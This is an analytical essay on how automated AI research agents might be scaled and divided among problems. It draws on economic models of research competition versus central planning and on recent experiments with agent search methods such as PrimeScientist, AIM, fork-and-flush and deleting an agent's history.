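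*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* applies a similar model to the chips that run AI researchers, leaving out experiment compute. Under its preferred estimate of how strongly tasks depend on one another, unlimited AI copies that could do half of all research tasks would raise a laboratory's research capacity about sixfold. Widening the range of tasks AI can do also has a limit. If the chips supply nine times as much labour as the human staff, research capacity rises until AI can do 90% of tasks, then stays at ten times the human-only level because the same copies have to cover more tasks.

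Bottlenecks can also end a period of rapid progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an AI system that depends on two algorithms, only one of which AI agents can improve. Suppose the two algorithms use equal amounts of compute, and the agents reduce the amount one of them needs by a factor of 100. Total compute use falls by only about half, and further work on that algorithm can save at most another 1% of what remains. The paper calls this temporary acceleration a "growth spurt".

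### Making room for more agents

Some of these limits should be looser for AI agents than for people, because copies can easily share context, code and results. If a human team needed a day to hand over its results after each of the first nine layers, the ten-layer project would take 19 days. Agents that shared their results instantly would finish it in ten. For this reason, Trammell expects a large one-time rise in P when AI takes over research, but points out that a fast-growing population of agents could still reach the new limit.

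Better tools can also make more tasks available at once. An accurate simulator of the robot factory would let engineers test many changes in parallel without stopping the production line. If a simulator let agents in the ten-layer project combine each pair of layers, they would have five layers of 20 tasks, and 20 agents could finish in five days. But someone would first have to build the simulator and check its predictions.

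Agents can also get more out of scarce chips by looking for bugs before an experiment starts, watching it as it runs and stopping it once the answer is clear. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that AI systems able to code as well as the best human engineers, but much faster, would speed up research 1.2 to 2 times by reducing this waste, and another 1.2 to 2 times by making experiments smaller. Forethought's interviewees estimated the benefit of smaller experiments at anywhere from 5% to tenfold.

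Fast coding would also let a laboratory concentrate its chips on one project. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that giving a human team all of a company's chips instead of a fifth of them might make it only 1.5 times faster, because the chips would often sit idle while people wrote code. A team with very fast AI coders could start its next experiment almost immediately and might go five times faster. Concentrating the chips speeds up the most urgent project, but other agents have to wait or work without chips.

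Thinking faster can be more useful than adding agents, because it speeds up tasks that must be done in sequence. In the ten-layer project, ten agents working ten times as fast would finish in a day, while 100 agents working at normal speed would still need ten days. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that making every researcher at an AI company 30 times faster would speed up software progress about sevenfold, and that having 30 times as many of them would then only triple that rate. The sevenfold figure is based on their lowered version of the Slack poll result, and the poll's own median would give a factor of about 14.

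Faster thinking helps less when agents spend much of their time waiting for results. If half of each day-long task in the ten-layer project consisted of running an experiment, ten agents that thought ten times as fast would need 5.5 days, instead of the one day they would need without experiments. Even agents that thought infinitely fast would need five days. Extra chips would let them run more experiments at the same time, but to finish in under five days they would need faster chips, or shorter experiments that were just as informative.

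## How competition and central planning assign researchers to problems

Most human scientists choose their own problems and compete for recognition, jobs and patents. Copies of an AI model inside one company don't have these reasons to compete, so a company that directs all its agents could avoid any crowding that comes from rivalry.

### Two researchers and two problems

Suppose solving problem A is worth 10 units and solving problem B is worth 6. Two equally able researchers each pick a problem, and each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success. Whoever solves a problem first gets the whole reward. If both solve the same one, each is equally likely to have been first.

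If both researchers pick problem A, there is a 75% chance that at least one of them solves it. Together they can expect 7.5 units, or 3.75 each. A researcher who switched to B could expect only 3, so neither switches. A planner who sent one researcher to each problem could expect 8 units in total, 5 from A and 3 from B.

The second researcher on A raises the expected total by 2.5 but can expect to receive 3.75. The other 1.25 comes from the first researcher, whose expected reward drops from 5 to 3.75. A planner ignores this transfer and compares the 2.5 with the 3 available on B.

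*On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) works out when rivals and a planner would choose differently. In this example, the planner splits the researchers if B is worth more than 5, while rivals split only if it is worth more than 7.5. Rivalry therefore does harm only when B is worth between 5 and 7.5. If B were worth 4, for instance, even the planner would send both researchers to A.

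The same comparison works with many researchers and many problems. In one version, the values of problems follow a Pareto distribution and each researcher stays with one problem. With the same workforce, a planner then gets at most about 20% more value than competing researchers do, and the gap is widest at a tail index of about 1.35. At the index of 2.5 from the earlier examples, Hopenhayn and Squintani's formula gives 13%.

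Their equations also imply that, as long as some problems remain too poor for anyone to work on, total value grows as M^(1 − 1/a) under both competition and central planning, where M is the number of researchers and a is the tail index. This is the same exponent as on the ranked list. Replacing competition with central planning in this model therefore raises output for any number of researchers but leaves the parallel exponent λ unchanged.

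### How credit can spread researchers out

Competition looks better when compared with a group of selfless researchers who have no planner. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule using one of two methods. Everyone agrees that an individual is more likely to succeed with the first method, so every chemist uses it, although the group would have a better chance if some of them tried the second.

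Kitcher gives the chance that a method succeeds with n researchers as

p · (1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the method's chance of success with unlimited researchers, and k measures how quickly extra researchers help. Kitcher also assumes that at most one of the methods can work, so the two chances add up. With N researchers in total, the best number to put on the first method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

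For example, suppose p is 0.6 for the first method and 0.3 for the second, and k is 0.1. A group of seven or fewer should all use the first method, but a larger group should split between the two. The table compares three ways of choosing. In the middle row, everyone who uses the successful method has an equal chance of getting the credit.

| How researchers choose | Split of 20 | Chance of success | Split of 1,000 | Chance of success |
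|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each uses the more promising method | 20 and 0 | 52% | 1,000 and 0 | 60% |
| Each seeks credit | 18 and 2 | 56% | 667 and 333 | 90% |
| A planner assigns them | 13 and 7 | 59% | 503 and 497 | 90% |

Credit-seekers do better than the selfless chemists because someone with a poor chance of winning a crowded race gains by trying the neglected method. But too many credit-seekers still choose the first method, for the same reason that both researchers choose problem A. Kitcher and the economists who criticise races are therefore consistent here. Competing for credit spreads researchers more widely than if they all followed the best-looking method, but less widely than a good planner would.

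Companies that run AI agents could get the result in the top row. Agents with no interest in credit, each told to use the most promising method, would behave like the selfless chemists. Removing rivalry without replacing it with a planner or some other rule could make crowding worse.

Michael Strevens argues in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that the priority rule is especially good at dividing effort efficiently among research programmes. Under this rule, the first scientist to make a discovery gets the credit, and anyone who comes second gets little or none, however close the race was. A second discovery of the same thing adds little benefit for society, so giving little credit for it discourages scientists from joining a race they will probably lose.

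That defence depends on first discoveries being right. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) objects that the priority rule systematically discourages replication, so errors can survive. A forum post on Kitcher's argument, *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”*, raises the worry that scientists who seek glory rather than truth might publish fraudulent results.

Kleinberg and Oren (2011), in *Mechanisms for (mis)allocating scientific credit*, find that the most natural way of dividing credit generally leads researchers to a worse allocation than a planner would choose, and that apparently unfair credit can correct this. In the two-researcher example, if the field gave 8 units of credit for solving B, although it is worth only 6, one researcher would switch to B, because her expected credit would be 4 there and 3.75 on A. Fame can have the same effect. If one researcher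 is so well known that she gets all the credit whenever both solve A, the unknown researcher gets credit for A only when he succeeds and she fails. His expected credit from A is then 2.5, so he prefers B.

Fear of being scooped, or beaten to publication, can also narrow the gap between competition and central planning. *Incentives in Choosing Academic Research Projects* (Carmon, Fosli and Gruver, 2018), a student project, extends Kleinberg and Oren's model by adding a penalty for this risk. With the penalty, a planner could produce less than 1.5 times as much as competition among equally able researchers, rather than up to twice as much.

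### Hot problems, easy problems and similar methods

Rivals can also choose methods that are too alike. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) studies two teams in a winner-takes-all race where society benefits only from the better result. Suppose each team has a 50% chance of solving a problem worth 10. If they use the same method and always succeed or fail together, the chance that anyone solves it is 50%. If one team moves to an independent method, that chance rises to 75%, and society's expected benefit rises by 2.5. The team that moves gains only 1.25, because its rival also becomes more likely to win alone. If moving costs 2, a planner would pay for it but neither team would.

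Dasgupta and Maskin conclude that competition produces too many simultaneous discoveries, makes rivals take too much risk, and pushes technology forward too fast. They still see value in parallel work when it consists of different attempts at an uncertain problem. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, find that firms have no preference for similar projects as such. In both analyses, rivals would use different methods if doing so cost them nothing. A single owner has a stronger reason to pay for variety because it receives the whole 2.5.

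In *The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017), firms race mainly for easy inventions that are worth less to society, because a rival may take them first. They also work on difficult inventions when they can keep a larger share of the value. To correct these choices, a government would have to know about inventions that firms could have made but didn't. Patents and prizes, however, reward only inventions that exist. According to a version of the abstract on the blog Marginal Revolution (2017), they may even be worse than having no policy.

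In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, competing researchers crowd into the problems with the highest expected return, which may be very valuable or just easy. The biggest losses from competition appear over time. One reason is that competing researchers hurry too much. If a valuable problem stays unsolved today, a planner can still assign someone to it tomorrow, but a competing researcher expects somebody else to have taken it by then.

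The other reason is that every loser must find a new problem when a race ends. Suppose the poorest problem anyone works on is worth 6, and each researcher loses 0.5 by changing problems. Researchers will keep joining a problem worth 10 until eight are working on it. When one succeeds, all eight have to move, for a total loss of 4, so society is left with 6. If each loses only 0.1 by moving, forty researchers join and the total loss is again 4, so competition still reduces the value of every good problem to that of the poorest one in use.

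Using values estimated from patents, Hopenhayn and Squintani calculate that competition achieves 28% of what a planner could at one cost of moving researchers between problems, and about 17% as that cost approaches zero. If moving is free, the loss disappears because everyone works on the best remaining problem, as a planner would want. The estimates are rough, and the abrupt change at zero depends on competitors exploiting even tiny differences in return. Real scientists have specialised skills and equipment, which should keep too many of them from crowding into one problem. Copies of an AI model have fewer such ties. A single owner would benefit from moving them easily between problems, while rivals with equally mobile agents could waste that advantage by crowding into the same ones.

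The similarity of copies could also make rivalry more harmful by drawing too many of them to popular topics. Olszewski (2018), in *A theory of citations*, models researchers who try to maximise their citations and finds that they write too much on popular topics. The distortion is probably larger in fields where people are equally good at every topic. A specialist has a reason to stay on an unpopular topic, but a model with broad abilities could just as easily join the popular one. This matters even within one company if it rewards each agent for its own results instead of its contribution to the total.

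### Races among human scientists

The best evidence on races comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They deposit each finished structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public database that keeps it hidden until about the time of publication. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) could therefore identify races in which teams had independently solved the same structure before either result was public. They found 1,611 between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

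That 5% covers only races in which both teams had finished. It leaves out teams that gave up earlier or learned of a rival's result before depositing their own, so more work was probably duplicated than the figure shows. But a protein has one correct structure, so exact duplication is more likely than in fields with open-ended questions.

Being scooped did less damage than winner-takes-all models assume. The scooped paper received 44% of the two papers' combined citations, and scooped teams published about 85% of their projects. But scientists greatly overestimated the danger. The 822 structural biologists surveyed put the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27%, compared with about 3% in the data. They also expected a scooped paper to receive 59% fewer citations than the winner's, when the measured penalty was 21%. If Carmon and colleagues are right that fear of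 being scooped spreads researchers out, this pessimism may do some good.

In their companion paper, *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein examine how races affect quality. They used facts that scientists knew before starting to predict how many citations each structure would attract, then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. The more promising structures were 60% more likely to be in a race. Scientists finished them more than two months faster, and the structures' quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower on measures such as the resolution of the data.

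Promising structures might be lower in quality because they are harder to solve. Hill and Stein tested this by looking at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aim to deposit a wide variety of structures. Only about 20% of these teams' structures appear in journals, compared with more than 80% of other scientists' structures, so the teams have less reason to hurry. The link between promise and low quality was weaker in these groups, which suggests that competition causes part of it. In a separate survey experiment, scientists from several fields who believed that a project was very competitive planned to work faster and do fewer quality checks.

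These groups are the closest human equivalent to agents with a single owner. Their example suggests that researchers who don't need to publish first are more careful with important problems. Other teams eventually made up most of the quality lost in races, but usually by running whole new experiments. Hill and Stein estimate that this has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total since 1971. Some of that money might have funded work on new problems if the first team had taken longer. The comparison doesn't show how much more a planned field would discover overall.

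Evidence from larger fields bears less directly on rivalry. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When a field published more papers in a year, citations went disproportionately to papers already well known, and new papers were less likely to become highly cited. Chu and Evans argue that overloaded readers fall back on familiar work. AI agents can read far more than people, so they may be less overloaded, but they would still start from a literature shaped by human overload. Citations also measure what scientists pay attention to, which isn't always what they work on.

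Covid-19 drug trials show how much researchers can crowd onto the same problem when time is short. *Data Show Panic and Disorganization Dominate the Study of Covid-19 Drugs*, an analysis by the health news outlet STAT, covered about 1,200 trials designed by July 2020. One in six, or about 200, were to test the malaria drugs hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine, and 39% of all the trials were to enrol fewer than 100 patients. A few repeats would have been useful, but not 200, and small trials can rarely settle whether a drug saves lives. Both drugs were old and cheap, so a race for patents is an unlikely explanation. Researchers seem to have favoured the same drugs and had nobody to divide the work among them.

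### One company or several rivals

A single company can solve the two-researcher example by sending one agent to each problem. Hopenhayn and Squintani attribute the market's failure to the lack of ownership over unsolved problems. Patents give people rights only over solutions, so they don't stop everyone from working on the same problem. A company can reserve a problem for some of its agents. It still has to do so deliberately, because copies of an agent favour the same problems even when they aren't competing.

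One owner can also share partial results more freely. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) models scientists who can either join a race to solve an important problem or carry on with their ordinary work. Publishing partial results usually helps the other scientists, but it can delay the final solution, because some scientists collect credit for the easy stages and then leave. They would have stayed to the end if only a complete solution had earned credit. A company can share every intermediate result among its agents and still keep as many of them on the hard stages as it wants.

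Rival companies have much more to lose from secrecy. Suppose output grows with the number of agents to the power λ = 0.6, as on the Pareto list with a tail index of 2.5. If four companies with 2,500 agents each work secretly down the same list, each gets 44% as far as one company with 10,000 agents would. Because they all solve the same problems, together they also know only 44% as much. Secrecy wastes more when extra agents would add more to output, so if λ were 1, they would know only 25% as much.

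Real companies would waste less than this because they don't all have the same list and their secrets leak. Dasgupta and Maskin cite a history of the transistor that estimates that, by the end of 1947, perhaps 25 organisations could have made one just from knowing it was possible. An AI company that releases a much better model shows its rivals that some large improvement exists, even without explaining how it works. The rivals then know which direction is promising but have to repeat much of the work.

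*The road not taken* finds that tougher competition between products leads firms to specialise their research, so they duplicate each other less and try a wider variety of approaches. Competition can also increase the total amount of research, which is typically too low even after allowing for duplication. Jones and Williams attribute the shortfall mainly to inventors receiving only part of the benefit, and in their model it disappeared only when crowding was extreme and interest rates were very high. If one company bought out all its rivals and cut the combined research budget, the loss of research could outweigh the savings from better coordination.

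### When the planner is wrong

The planners discussed so far know what each problem is worth. A real planner may rank the problems badly, and every agent then works from the same mistaken ranking. Kitcher gives the example of continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, apparently rigorous calculations showed that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces, but a few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory. A planner who trusted the calculations and moved every geologist to other problems would have acted reasonably but delayed the field's progress.

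Suppose exactly one of five research directions will work, and progress on a direction equals the square root of the number of agents working on it. In one case, a single company has all 1,000 agents. Its favourite direction has a 60% chance of being right, and each of the others has a 10% chance. In the other, five rivals have 200 agents each and keep their results secret. Each rival backs one direction, with the same 60% chance of being right.

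| Arrangement | Chance that everyone misses the right direction | Expected progress |
|---|---|---|
| One company, all agents on its favourite | 40% | 19 |
| One company, 900 on its favourite and 25 on each other direction | 0% | 20 |
| Five rivals who judge independently | 1% | 14 |
| Five rivals who all judge alike | 40% | 8.5 |

Independent rivals almost never miss the right direction, but they make less progress because most of them repeat the same work. The single company does best by keeping a small part of its workforce on directions it thinks are probably wrong. This removes the risk of total failure and slightly raises expected progress, since the last 100 agents would have added little to the direction it thinks is most likely right.

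The bottom row may be the most relevant to AI. Competition protects against mistakes only if rivals make different ones, and Tang and Yang found that ideas from two different models were only a little more varied than ideas from one. Five companies whose agents share the same blind spots would duplicate each other's work and still risk all making the same mistake, as they would under a single plan.

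In principle, then, one company can do everything that several can and coordinate better, but to do so it has to approve projects that its own managers doubt. *Market Structure, Organizational Structure, and R&D Diversity* identifies conditions under which larger hierarchies invest in fewer projects. Suppose each manager independently approves half of all good but unusual ideas. If an idea needs approval from two managers in one company, a quarter of such ideas are approved. If its inventor can instead take it to two companies, each with one manager, three quarters are approved by at least one. If the managers were AIs copied from one model, a second opinion would change little in either case, and a good idea that the model undervalues would be rejected at every company.

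The number of doubtful directions a company should support depends partly on what each attempt costs. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) treats parallel projects as a hedge against uncertainty. When a few outcomes are worth far more than the rest and nobody knows which, the best number of attempts rises as the cost of each one falls. Cheap agents should therefore let a company pursue more unpopular ideas, at least where testing them takes little experiment compute. The planner also has less reason to trust its favourites if agents rank ideas only slightly better than chance, as Kanke found they did before any experiments had run.

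## Methods for dividing agents among research directions

A planner who can't tell in advance which research directions are good can find out by trying some of them. Each attempt uses resources but gives the planner a better idea of where to look next. The planner therefore has to keep choosing between exploring new directions and refining the best one so far.

Suppose every attempt in a familiar direction yields 6 units of progress. An unfamiliar direction has a 30% chance of yielding 9 units per attempt and a 70% chance of yielding 3. One attempt there yields 4.8 units on average, so a planner with a single attempt left should stay with the familiar direction. With three or more attempts left, the planner should try the unfamiliar direction once, then continue with whichever is better. Over ten attempts, this yields 66.9 units on average, compared with 60 from staying with the familiar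 direction throughout.

What an agent learns can help only the attempts that start afterwards. The table shows the best expected result from the same ten attempts as more of them run at once.

| Agents | Rounds | Expected progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 66.9 |
| 5 | 2 | 63.3 |
| 10 | 1 | 60.0 |

Ten simultaneous agents should all use the familiar direction, because none of them could act on a discovery in time. They finish in a tenth of the time but make 10% less progress. This loss is separate from problem dilution and duplicated work, and it would remain even if the agents coordinated perfectly.

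*AIRA_2* (2026) gives a formula for choosing between more agents and more time on a fixed stock of chips:

score = 100 · g / (g + 1), where g = k · log(c·t + 1) · log(b·N + 1)

Here N is the number of agents, t is the running time, and k, b and c are constants fitted to experiments. The researchers assumed diminishing returns to both agents and time when they chose the formula. The formula also implies that enough agents could get a nearly perfect score however short the running time. Trammell's example of doubling a factory's productivity in ten minutes shows why that can't hold for very large groups.

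### A tree of research plans

Many recent research agents build on autoresearch, a simple loop that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026. An agent changes a program that trains a small language model, runs the training for five minutes and checks the score. It keeps the change if the score has improved and reverts it otherwise, then tries another change. Because the agent always works from the latest successful version, its first few successes strongly influence everything it tries later.

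PrimeScientist, described in *PRIMESCIENTIST* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026), stores research plans in a tree, so it keeps the alternatives that the basic loop would abandon. Each plan is a document that states a question or a proposed change and how to test it. One agent carries out a plan by writing code and running experiments. Another reads the results and writes up to three new plans, which become branches of the old one. An untested plan can stay in the tree while work continues elsewhere.

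To decide what to do next, the system picks among branches at random, giving each one a weight of

(branch value)^α, where α = min(1/r, 10)

The branch value is the average score, from 0 to 1, of the tested plans on that branch, and r is the share of the budget remaining. As the budget runs down, α rises and the system increasingly favours branches with higher values. The table shows this for two branches with values of 0.8 and 0.6.

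| Budget left | α | Chance of picking the better branch |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 57% |
| 50% | 2 | 64% |
| 25% | 4 | 76% |
| 10% or less | 10 | 95% |

At the start, the system divides its effort almost evenly between the two branches, because it still has time to use whatever it learns. Near the end, it mostly refines the better branch. The split depends on the ratio between the branches' values, so it stays nearly even when both values are high. With values of 0.98 and 0.96, the better branch gets only 55% of the effort at the end.

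An untested plan has no score, so the system rates it by combining its parent's value with the planning agent's estimate of the plan's chances. The system stops considering any plan that scores more than 0.05 below its parent's branch value. This saves effort on poor plans, but one unlucky experiment could rule out a good plan, as happened to the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied.

Yu and colleagues tested PrimeScientist on 12 tasks in which an agent had to rediscover published findings about AI. The score measured how well the agent's conclusions matched the published ones. PrimeScientist averaged 0.774, which was 10.3% higher than the basic loop's 0.702. It also averaged 13.3 attempts per task, 50.6% fewer than the basic loop's 27. PrimeScientist ran each plan twice and kept the higher score, so it tested only about seven plans per task.

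One task was to explain why separately trained neural networks tend to learn the same images early. PrimeScientist's first plan scored 0.689. The planning agent proposed two lines of experiments, one with incorrect image labels and one with different network designs. A follow-up to the second line scrambled the structure of the images and raised the score to 0.857. The basic loop took 30 attempts to reach the same score, compared with 12 for PrimeScientist.

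Both systems had the same budget of 1.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads or writes) for each task. PrimeScientist made fewer attempts partly because it used 38% of its tokens for planning, by Yu and colleagues' count. It therefore replaced some experiments with planning, without reducing the total amount of AI work. That would suit a laboratory with plenty of agents and few chips for experiments, although Yu and colleagues did not hold experiment compute or running time equal.

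The 10.3% figure is uncertain because it comes from one search per system on each task. One task, about bias in multiple-choice answers, accounts for much of the lead, and without it the averages are 0.753 and 0.727. On four tasks, the basic loop also reached a separate limit of 30 attempts, so it may have stopped before using all its tokens. Yu and colleagues ran three searches per system on six code-optimisation tasks, where both systems averaged 0.436 and PrimeScientist made 24% fewer attempts.

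Planning can also use more tokens than it saves. On a task to speed up a small database, the basic loop scored 0.52 and PrimeScientist 0.42 when each had 250,000 tokens. With a million tokens, PrimeScientist led 0.57 to 0.54.

To measure how much the weighting rule contributed, Yu and colleagues kept the tree and tried other ways of choosing branches. On eight tasks, the adaptive rule averaged 0.598. Always choosing the best branch averaged 0.563, and a standard rule that favours rarely tried branches averaged 0.551. Choosing at random averaged 0.546, about 91% of the adaptive rule's score.

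In a further test with a smaller model, the adaptive rule again scored highest, at 0.537. Fixing α at 3 scored 0.452, below both random choice (0.502) and fixing α at 10 (0.507). There is no obvious reason for the middle setting to score lowest. Each fixed rule had only two searches per task, so chance may explain much of the difference.

### Choosing ideas before writing programs

An agent that keeps rewriting a program may produce many versions of the same idea. AIM, a system Choi and colleagues built, tries to avoid this by choosing an idea first and then having a separate agent write the program. For each agent, the system decides whether to explore or refine twice, first when it chooses a cluster of related ideas and again when it chooses an idea within that cluster. It could send an agent to the most promising cluster but give it one of the lower-ranked ideas there.

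An auditing step then checks whether each program carries out the idea it was supposed to test. If it doesn't, the system rewrites the description of the idea to match the program, so that the score doesn't count for or against the wrong idea. The system also decides how many agents to run in the next round. A large round tests more ideas at once, while several small rounds let earlier results guide later choices, as in the example with ten attempts.

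Choi and colleagues also tested the system with its other parts removed, on the task of speeding up a core computation in language models. The full system scored 90.5. It scored 89.2 without the explicit choices between exploring and refining, and 88.1 with a fixed schedule of five rounds of five agents. The largest drop was to 85.9, without either the clusters or the rankings. Each version was run three times, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

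AIM averaged 67.0% on five tasks that involved speeding up software, 1.6 percentage points more than the best rival system. On five longer tasks, which involved training models and programming graphics chips, it averaged 55.8%, 4.9 points more than the best rival. About two thirds of that lead came from one task, choosing 5,000 training examples from a pool of 50,000. AIM scored 61.8 on it, and the rival with the next-best average scored 45.1. But AdaEvolve, a system that repeatedly refines programs, scored 82.7. Choi and colleagues suspect that carefully tuning a single recipe helped more on this task than searching for new approaches.

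Their calculation of how many directions a group must try also shows when breadth is worthwhile. If G out of K directions are competitive, trying C of them gives at least a 1 − δ chance of finding a competitive one when

C ≥ (K/G) · ln(1/δ)

If half of the directions are competitive, the group needs to try only six for a 95% chance, compared with about 60 in the earlier example, and can spend the rest of its effort on refinement. The programs from two of the tasks fit this account. In the task of speeding up the core computation, many approaches are possible but few help a lot, and systems that chose ideas first explored a much wider range of programs. In the task of sorting numbers quickly, the main method was largely fixed, and the two kinds of system differed much less.

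The formula assumes that one attempt is enough to show how good a direction is. Ning and colleagues' results with repeated implementations suggest that it often isn't, so finding a competitive direction could take more attempts than the formula predicts. On the other hand, the formula leaves out anything the planner knows about which directions are better, and AIM's rankings should reduce the number of directions the planner needs to try.

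### Agents that settle on one approach

In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent eight times on a programming-contest problem. Each run improved and then levelled off, with final scores ranging from 68.3 to 100. The gaps remained even with much more compute.

Cai and colleagues asked a language model to judge which programs took similar approaches, and used its answers to map what the runs had tried. The programs formed five regions, which the researchers call idea basins, and each run stayed mostly in one. Across five tasks, the maps correctly predicted 85% of the similarity judgements not used to draw them. Assuming that programs from the same run were alike predicted 56%.

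All eight runs began from the same point, so the differences between them arose by chance. Maryanskyy and colleagues found that copies hardly differed when each gave a single answer. Over a long run, however, a small early difference can lead an agent to a different approach, because it keeps building on its own earlier work. Copies of one model may therefore duplicate each other less on long projects than one would expect from their first ideas. Even so, the eight runs covered only five regions, and several runs settled in poor ones.

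Cai and colleagues' method, fork-and-flush, lets an agent leave a poor region without losing all its work. It starts with four agents, each with about 6% of the budget, and continues with whichever scores best. After using a third of the budget, and again after two thirds, the method starts four new branches from the leading agent's files. Each branch gets the files but not the conversation that produced them, because an agent that can see its earlier reasoning tends to return to the same approach. After each branch has used roughly another 6% of the budget, the best one continues alone.

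Fork-and-flush discards nine of its 12 branches, which together use more than half of the budget. It still did better than two simpler approaches with the same budget. On 13 tasks, with scores scaled so that the worst run on each task gets 0 and the best gets 1, fork-and-flush averaged 0.78. The best of four independent runs, each with a quarter of the budget, averaged 0.54, and one run with the whole budget averaged 0.47. Further tests on 11 of the tasks measured the effect of each step.

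| Method | Average scaled score |
|---|---|
| One long run | 0.45 |
| Clearing the conversation only | 0.55 |
| Branching only | 0.57 |
| Branching and clearing the conversation | 0.71 |

The scaling can make tiny improvements look as important as large ones. Fork-and-flush raised the average score from 23.7 to 57.5 on one contest problem, but only from 72.6 to 72.8 on a network-layout task. It had the best average on every task except a code-breaking one, where it solved an average of 145 of 200 problems and a long uninterrupted run solved an average of 155.

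A run on a shape-packing task shows how the method can work. At 71% of the budget, three of the four new branches stayed close to the existing approach, while the fourth immediately moved to a different region of the map, about 43 times as far as an agent normally moves between submissions. The run's final score was 93.9, compared with 84.6 for a typical single run.

In each later round, the researchers also told two of the four branches to choose a fundamentally different approach. Those branches won 81 of 178 rounds, or 46%, so the instruction made no measurable difference. The instruction didn't include a direction to explore, whereas Wen and colleagues assigned starting directions in their experiment.

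Branching works only if some branches do better than others, and this depends on how hard the task is. Cai and colleagues studied this with logic puzzles in which a model had to satisfy as many conditions as possible. On easy puzzles every run succeeded, and on very hard ones every run failed, so repeated runs made little difference. Results varied most when a model scored about halfway between random guessing and a strong conventional program. Extra copies should therefore be most useful on problems that a model can partly solve, and for a better model these would be harder problems.

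### Deleting the record of past attempts

In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), Tan, Zhou and colleagues deleted more of an agent's history. They compared three arrangements, running each one three times with the same total spending per run ($20 or $40, depending on the task). The first was a single agent, and the second was four agents working separately. In the third, four agents could see each other's programs and scores. Three times during each of these runs, the researchers' software deleted every conversation and every program except the best one, and all four agents started again from that program.

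| Task | One agent | Four separate agents | Team with forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest problem (thousands of points) | 795 | 964 | 1,103 |
| Movement puzzle (score) | 64.0 | 70.2 | 80.8 |
| Processor program (cycles, lower is better) | 1,426 | 1,220 | 1,097 |
| Language-model training (error, lower is better) | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.961 |

On the contest problem, four separate agents scored 21% higher than one agent on average, but their best run was only 5% better than the single agent's best, so much of the benefit came from avoiding bad runs. On language-model training, splitting the money among four agents did not improve results.

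Agents became more cautious as their history grew. On the contest problem, the team's typical edits shrank from about 150 lines to 30 before the first deletion, and its agents did about a quarter as much reasoning per proposal. On the processor task, single agents proposed nothing in 532 of 763 turns, and those turns used two thirds of the money. One agent that had reached 1,710 cycles wrote, "I've reached the practical limit of this machine configuration". It later reached 1,644, and the team with forgetting reached 1,077.

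A separate experiment on the contest problem started from runs that had stalled and gave each agent 30 more proposals. When agents kept their history, a single agent improved by 1.6%, four separate agents by 1.9% and a team by 1.4%. With forgetting, the gains were 4.5%, 7.0% and 9.2%, and the proposals cost 38% to 49% less because the agents had much less text to reread. The team's gain with forgetting varied widely across its three runs, so its advantage over separate agents is uncertain.

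After a fresh start, the agents still benefited from seeing each other's work. In one run on the processor task, the team had stalled at 1,201 cycles. After a deletion, an agent tried a very different method. Its first attempt took 1,409 cycles, and its second matched the starting point. The agent then borrowed a small trick from another agent's program and reached 1,136 cycles. Without that program, it might have given up on the method.

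Later deletions helped less. On the contest problem, the average score rose by 11.2% after the first deletion and by 1.7% after the third. More exploration therefore also had diminishing returns, at least with the same model and four agents.

Deleting the record may also lead new agents to repeat failed experiments. That wastes little when a test takes minutes, as in these tasks, but would waste a lot if each experiment were a long training run. Fork-and-flush reduces this risk by keeping the files, although Tan and colleagues didn't test whether keeping them works better than keeping only the best program.

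### How to organise a team

*An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (Shen, Yi and colleagues, March 2026) compared two ways of organising agents trying to improve a small language model. In one, three workers made separate proposals and a coordinator tried to combine the successful ones. In the other, specialists in network design, training settings and efficiency took turns editing one program before testing it.

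The separate workers found seven improvements over 50 rounds with five-minute training runs, and the specialists found three. But the separate workers could test three or four proposals per round, while the specialists usually tested only one, so the specialists may have found as many improvements per training run, or more.

The separate workers were more reliable but tended to repeat themselves. Over several rounds, they kept shrinking the same part of the network, from 4 times its base width to 0.75 times. The specialists made more varied changes and sometimes altered several connected parts of the model at once. But their programs failed more often, because one specialist's faulty edit could conflict with another's work. Shen and colleagues used fairly weak models, and stronger ones would probably make fewer such errors.

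Larger teams aren't always better. *AutoScientists* (2026) reports that nine agents were not the best number for every task, though on one biology task every team of up to nine did better than a single agent. It recommends running only as many experiment agents as the available computing power can support. Duplicate proposals, rediscovered dead ends, and rising communication overhead without better results are signs that a team has grown too large.

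### From a few agents to a thousand

A team can also look better organised simply because it does more work. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* points out that the same agents score higher if they make several attempts and only the best counts. Yu, Cai, Tan and their colleagues reduced this problem by giving each method the same budget. But with a fixed budget, every extra agent leaves less for the others, so these experiments can show how to divide a budget but not how much a laboratory would gain from adding both agents and computing power.

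*Agensh* (2026) comes closer to that question by giving groups of different sizes the same six hours, so larger groups used more total resources. The agents had to recreate existing software and were scored on the share of tests their versions passed. On pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, one agent scored 33.9%, 128 agents scored 50.9% and 1,024 scored 55.1%. Each doubling added about 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents and about 1.4 after that.

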